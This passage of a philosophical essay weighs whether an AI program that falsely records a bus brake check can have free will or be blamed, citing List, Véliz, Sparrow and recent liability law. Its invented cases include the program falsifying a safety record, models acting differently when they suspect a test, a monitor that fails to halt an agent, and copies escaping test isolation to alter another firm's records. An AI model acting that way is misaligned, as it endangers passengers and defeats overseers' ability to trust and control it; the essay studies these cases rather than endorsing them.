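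The replays also bear on whether the program could have done otherwise in List's sense. The seed does not affect what the program knows or aims at, so if his account applies to the program, the 300 unaltered replays without a false entry are evidence that it could have done otherwise. His critics would answer that the program had only one seed that evening and made the false entry every time it ran with that seed.

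A program may behave better in a replay than at work if the text suggests a test. Gema and colleagues searched the reasoning of 15 models for signs that they suspected one. For 11 of the models, fewer than 5 per cent of the runs in any condition contained such signs, but for one of the others the figure reached 14.1 per cent. A sudden warning about injuries in routine maintenance notes might also make a program suspect a test.

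The rates cannot show where the program's responses came from either. If one company deliberately trained a program to put punctuality before safety, and another's picked up the same tendency by accident, the two programs could produce identical tables, and a reader could tell them apart only by their training histories. The rates also cannot show whether a program cares about passengers or has merely learned to be cautious when a text mentions injury.

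### A record that nobody understands

The largest model that Gema and colleagues tested has 1.6 trillion weights. Reading one weight per second without stopping would take a person about 50,000 years and teach them nothing about brakes. The activations add more numbers for every token. Engineers could store all of these numbers, along with the seed and the full training history, and replay the computation exactly to confirm that their record was complete. They might still be unable to say why the program made the false entry instead of asking for a check.

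The program would be in no better position than its engineers. It is limited in predicting its own choice, and its input normally doesn't include a record of its activations. The engineers could give it the record afterwards, as somebody gave Dana hers, but without an explanation the program could interpret the numbers no better than they could. The false entry would then be causally transparent, although neither the program nor its engineers understood it. If the injured passenger asked the program for its reasons, it could list every cause of the entry without answering his question.

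## Whether a machine with such a record can be blamed, and who answers for its harm

The program may be unable to tell the passenger why it made the false entry, but Dana might also have been wrong about her reasons before she read her record. Whether he could blame the program as he blames her depends on whether it meets the conditions she meets.

### List's test for AI systems

List applies the same three conditions for free will to machines as to people: intentional agency (acting on beliefs and desires), alternative possibilities to choose from, and causal control over what one does. To test whether a machine meets them, he asks whether supposing that it does gives a clearly better explanation of its behaviour.

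The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work List draws on, held that anything we can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to it is, by definition, an intentional system. List treats the success of such explanations only as evidence that something is an intentional system. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

Critics object that a language model may answer different users inconsistently and may only be producing text that fits statistical patterns. List replies that a system trained only to predict text could still develop internal states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. If the depot's engineers found a state in the program that reliably distinguished checked buses from unchecked ones, they would have some evidence that the program had beliefs about brakes.

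List thinks that any agent has alternatives. To explain why the program made a false entry rather than asking a mechanic for a check, we have to suppose that it could have done either. The underlying arithmetic may have allowed only one outcome, but List looks for alternatives at the level of the program's goals and information, just as he looks for Dana's at the level of beliefs and desires.

Causal control requires that the program would not have made the false entry without the relevant goal, and that it would still have made the entry with that goal in other similar circumstances. Engineers could test this with replays. Suppose the program is instructed to release buses on time, and deleting that instruction cuts false entries from 700 in 1,000 replays to 20. The goal would then make a large difference to what the program does, and we would learn more from an explanation that mentioned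 the goal than from a list of activations.

List's conditions don't include unpredictability. Engineers can replay the program's decision and get the same result every time, but this doesn't count against the program, because people who choose for good reasons are often easy to predict too.

The test does exclude some machines that we understand very well. List sees no reason to credit a chess computer with free will. He thinks we can explain its play about as well by saying that it turns each board position into the next by a fixed rule as by saying that it considers every legal move and chooses the one it values most.

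This suggests that the depot's program could lose its free will once researchers understood its record well enough. List can answer that they would have discovered it never had free will, since explanations are only evidence of whether it does. Recording every number in the computation would not be enough to show this. Researchers would also have to show that those numbers explain the false entry as well as the program's goals do. A neuroscientist who had recorded every cell in Dana's brain would have to do the same to show that she never had free will.

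Passing the test would not make the program morally responsible. List considers free will necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. He thinks great apes, for example, plausibly have free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought.

### Martela's claim about current systems

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher in Finland, thinks that some current systems already pass List's test. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he studied two agents built on language models: Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone. In his abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he argues that the only viable way to explain what either agent does is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this functional free will. He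 doesn't claim that such agents are conscious or that their intentions alter physical causal chains.

Only Voyager can provide evidence about real systems, because Martela imagined Spitenik and decides what it does. Martela's claim about Voyager would be false if someone could explain its play equally well without mentioning goals. List avoids the phrase "functional free will" because it suggests a lesser version of some physical kind of free will. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents.

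Martela adds that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent itself. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of List, warns that developers could use an AI system's supposed agency to escape responsibility for what it does. It argues that List fails to distinguish functional autonomy from the free will that responsibility requires. According to the paper, an agent with such free will must be able to revise its ultimate ends in light of what it values, and this requires consciousness and reactive attitudes such as resentment. The paper concludes that no current AI system has this kind of free will.

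The charge against List is not entirely fair, because he says that free will is not enough for responsibility. He and his critics could agree that the program is not responsible and disagree only about whether to call what it has "free will". The warning about developers applies better to Martela's remark. Even if a program were responsible, its developer could be responsible too. If Dana's supervisor had told her to skip the checks, her free will would not have excused him.

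### Whether the log counts against the program

If the program can't be to blame because its log shows a process that could have gone only one way, then Dana can't be to blame in a deterministic world either, whether or not anyone has her record.

Suppose an agent is responsible only if more than one option was open to it, given exactly the same past and laws of nature. If the program's computation was deterministic, only one was. The engineers could change this by replacing the seed with numbers from radioactive decay, which physicists usually regard as undetermined. More than one entry would then be open to the program, but hardly anyone would be more willing to blame it. Libertarians can accept this, because they also require the agent to control which option it takes. Still, it suggests that determinism is not the main reason people hesitate to blame programs.

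The log does not rule out responsiveness to reasons either. In the invented replays, a warning about injury made false entries much rarer. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own is harder for the program to meet. On their original account, an agent must see itself as a fair target for reactions such as resentment. A program can easily write that it accepts the blame, but that statement is weak evidence that it sees itself this way.

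Pereboom thinks the source condition requires that factors beyond an agent's control did not determine the act. If he is right, neither Dana nor the program meets it. If the condition requires only that the act came from the agent's own goals and deliberation, a log could help show that the program met it.

The knowledge condition concerns what the program knew when it made the entry. The log would show whether it had received any report of a brake check, but it could have missed something in its input, just as an inspector can miss a line in a report. The engineers would need evidence that it represented the check as not done while writing that somebody had done it. Even then, it might not have understood why this mattered.

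### Moral understanding without feelings

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that an algorithm can't understand why harm matters because it feels nothing. She compares algorithms to imaginary creatures that behave just like people but have no experiences. Such a creature could hurt someone, but Véliz thinks it could not understand what that means without some experience of pain. She adds that a being without feelings cannot value anything. What we call its values would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights, so it could not act for moral reasons.

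Véliz also says that we cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it one way or another. That describes software that ranks job applicants better than it describes a language model, whose behaviour may change when someone adds a sentence that would also persuade a person. She could reply that the warning about an injured passenger was just another instruction to the program, and that responding to the words is not the same as caring about the passenger.

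Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, asks us to imagine building a robot with every capacity that moral agency needs except consciousness. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It would not know what pain feels like. Semler thinks the robot would still have a concept of pain, though an incomplete one, just as a blind person can have the concept of red. People also respond to moral reasons without feeling anything at the time, for example when they read a description of a rights violation and see that it counts against a plan. Feelings such as fear and frustration can make people act worse.

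Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities involved in moral understanding. Someone who understands why Dana's false entry was wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a mechanic who signs for a tyre he hasn't looked at. None of these abilities seems to require experience.

Semler's argument is about what is possible, and she doesn't claim that existing systems have these abilities. A language model might pass a written test of them and still make false entries. But Dana could probably have passed the same test on the evening she signed, so failing to act on moral understanding doesn't show that an agent lacks it.

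Véliz has a stronger case about caring than about understanding. On P. F. Strawson's account, resentment responds to a lack of goodwill, and Véliz says algorithms can have neither goodwill nor ill will. Semler's robot can want to do what is right, in the sense that it has a state that leads it to do so. If a colleague had checked the brakes out of a settled commitment to passengers' safety but felt nothing while doing it, the passengers could still be grateful for her goodwill, which supports Semler. Véliz can answer that the colleague's commitment matters because she is able to feel, even if she felt nothing that evening. Neither argument depends on whether anyone has a record of the causes.

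### Punishing something that cannot suffer

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer robots* that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine punishing or rewarding them, and that punishment requires suffering. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give its sensors electric shocks or destroy it. But if a grieving relative asked whether the robot had been punished enough, saying that it needed repairs would not answer the question. Its suffering would have to be real enough that, if it turned out innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it.

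Sparrow does not believe machines will ever reach that point. He adds that if they did, sending them to war would defeat the purpose of replacing soldiers, because we would have to mourn the machines as we mourn soldiers.

However, someone can deserve blame even if they cannot be punished. A murderer who dies before anyone identifies him is still to blame. Sparrow could reply that the murderer was at least the kind of being that could suffer. That reply is good if deserving blame means deserving to suffer, but weaker if blame is mainly a judgement that someone knowingly wronged another person, together with a demand that they acknowledge it.

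A forward-looking response doesn't require suffering. The engineers can retrain the program to make fewer false entries, but retraining alone isn't blame, just as replacing a worn brake pad isn't blaming the pad. They would be blaming the program only if they also addressed it as something that could recognise what it had done.

### A character that engineers installed

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a machine with consciousness, emotions and the ability to criticise its own values might not be responsible, because it matters how the machine came to have these capacities. In a story they take from Mele, a dean wants a philosopher called Beth to work as hard as her most industrious colleague, so he hires brainwashers to secretly replace her values with the colleague's. The two women now think alike, but Beth is not autonomous because her new values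 are not authentically hers. Hakli and Mäkelä think engineering a robot's character is more like brainwashing than like growing up.

Hakli and Mäkelä expect the reply that genes and upbringing determine human characters too, and answer that the kind of determination matters. In Mele's view, a value is not authentically a person's own if she cannot shed it and did not bring about that inability herself. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who takes over his father's values and becomes a mercenary, then has a crisis and becomes a peace activist. He could shed the values his father gave him. A robot can learn too, but it would do nothing without some initial objective, such as a reward to maximise, and they think it could not shed that objective.

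People also begin life with motives they did not choose and can hardly get rid of, such as wanting to avoid pain. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that a compelled motive need not come from an agent, so they can't set these motives aside on the ground that nobody designed them. They would have to show that fixed motives control more of what a machine does than of what a person does. That may be true of a robot that calculates the reward for each action before it acts, but it is less clearly true of a language model. Rewards during training help shape the model's weights, much as praise at school helped shape Dana, but it does not follow that the trained model pursues reward.

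Beth's case also differs from a new machine's because she had earlier values, which the brainwashers removed. A compatibilist might excuse Beth for this reason and still hold a machine responsible for acting on the only character it has ever had. Mele disagrees, saying that if a devil created an agent with values it could not shed, those values would be compelled even though the agent had no earlier ones. This will not persuade someone who is prepared to blame a man whose whole life a goddess planned from conception.

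A training history could show whether the developer had deliberately made the program willing to write false entries. If so, the developer would deserve blame whether or not the program did.

### A monitor that does not step in

A developer can run a second program that checks an agent's actions and halts it if necessary. Suppose such a monitor at the depot could have blocked the false entry and did not. This differs from Frankfurt's case, in which Black also stood by and did nothing, because Black would have intervened only if Jones had been about to do something other than what Black wanted. The monitor was designed to stop the false entry and would have let the program ask for a brake check, so the program still had an alternative. The monitor's inaction also affected the outcome, because halting the program would have kept the bus in the depot.

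Sartorio thinks absences can be causes. If so, the monitor's failure to act belongs in the complete record of the false entry, whereas Black's idle device is not in the record of Dana's choice.

The monitor would be more like Black if the developer had set it to replace any request for a check with an entry saying that the check was done. Suppose the program makes the false entry itself, without ever trying to request a check, so the monitor does nothing. By Frankfurt's reasoning, the idle monitor does not excuse the program if the program is otherwise open to blame. Because this monitor acts only on what the program sends out, the program could still have decided to ask for a check, just as Locke's man in the locked room could have decided to leave.

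If the monitor fails, we should look at the people who set it up and those who received its alerts. A supervisor who saw an alert in time and ignored it may share the blame, like an investigator who had Dana's record in time to stop her.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Normally we hold a machine's maker or operator responsible only if they could know and control what it would do. If the machine changes its behavior as it learns, nobody may have enough knowledge or control to be fairly blamed.

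Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons by ruling out the candidates for blame one at a time. He thinks the programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to make choices they could not predict. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He also thinks that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the officer who deploys it resembles one who orders artillery fire and accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Since he has already ruled out the machine, he concludes that nobody is responsible. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to using such robots in war.

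The case for a gap is weaker at the depot. A person is careless if she should have realised that the program might make a false entry and that someone could be hurt, even if she did not foresee the particular entry. If the developer warned the depot that this could happen, the depot took a known risk by letting the program release buses with no human check. If the developer tested too little to know, the developer was careless. By the tracing principle, these earlier decisions can make people blameworthy even if nobody could control the program that evening. Véliz worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame.

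But suppose both companies tested the program thoroughly, it never made a false entry in the tests, and the fault arose from a combination of circumstances that nobody had reason to expect. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a healthy driver has her first seizure at the wheel. The companies might still owe the passenger compensation, because someone can owe compensation without having done anything wrong.

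Giving a person the final decision doesn't always give us someone to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out that technology affects the decisions people make and how they make them. Sparrow describes pilots who have to trust a computer's display of which aircraft are hostile. Similarly, a depot supervisor who approved every release would have seen a completed brake check in the database and let the bus go. We could hardly blame her unless she had reason to doubt the entry.

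A record that engineers obtain after the injury doesn't change what anyone could foresee before it, but it may show that somebody did foresee the danger, for example if it includes an engineer's report of false entries during testing. The record also affects responsibility for later harm, because once the engineers have found that the program makes a false entry in 70 per cent of replays, neither company can call another false entry unforeseeable.

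### Meaningful human control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed conditions that would prevent such gaps. They wanted to explain "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons, and adapted Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control to do so. People have this control over a system if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
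- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. She also understands that other people may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A system could meet the tracking condition while running by itself, and a system that fails it would still fail if a supervisor approved hundreds of entries a night without time to read them. The depot's program seems to fail the tracking condition. Its users want safe buses, but it made false entries in most replays unless the notes mentioned danger or an audit. The prospect of an audit also reduced false entries more than the risk to a passenger did.

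To meet the tracing condition, someone would have had to learn enough about both the model and its use at the depot before the program began to release buses. The developer's staff may have understood the model but not how the depot would use it, while the depot's staff understood buses but not the model. The condition could therefore have failed even if the engineers had a complete record of the false entry, because the tracing condition, like the tracing principle, is not about tracing causes.

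### What the law requires

Courts can decide who should pay for a machine's harm without deciding whether the machine has free will. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that it did so autonomously. The governor approved the rule in October 2025 as part of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes.

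The rule removes only that defence. Defendants may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether others were at fault. If the passenger sued in California, the developer could argue that the brakes would have failed even after a proper check, or that the depot had ignored its warnings. The passenger would still have to establish a ground for liability, such as a lack of ordinary care, and the log could support either side's case.

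The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does more for people injured by products. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defects, even if they were not careless. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The passenger's claim could therefore still succeed even if nobody can interpret the log.

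The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to record events automatically while they operate. The companies that provide these systems, and the organisations that use them, must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. However, as the National Law Review reported in July, an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

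The Act may not class a program that schedules bus maintenance as high-risk. Even if it did, a log of events would be much less than a complete record, since it need not contain the model's activations or training history.

### When many agents act together

A record can be harder to interpret when many agents cause a harm together. Suppose a developer tests several hundred copies of the depot's program on computers it believes are cut off from the internet. The copies reach the internet anyway and exchange messages, and some of them break into another company's database and alter its maintenance records.

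The developer's logs could show which copies took part and in what order they acted. The logs would be weaker evidence of what the copies were trying to do, because judging that would depend partly on interpreting what the copies wrote, and models often leave real causes of their behavior out of their written reasoning.

The other company would still know whom to ask for an explanation. The developer's staff, not the copies, chose to run the test and designed the isolation that failed. The staff could deserve blame if they had been careless about either, whether or not the copies could deserve blame too.
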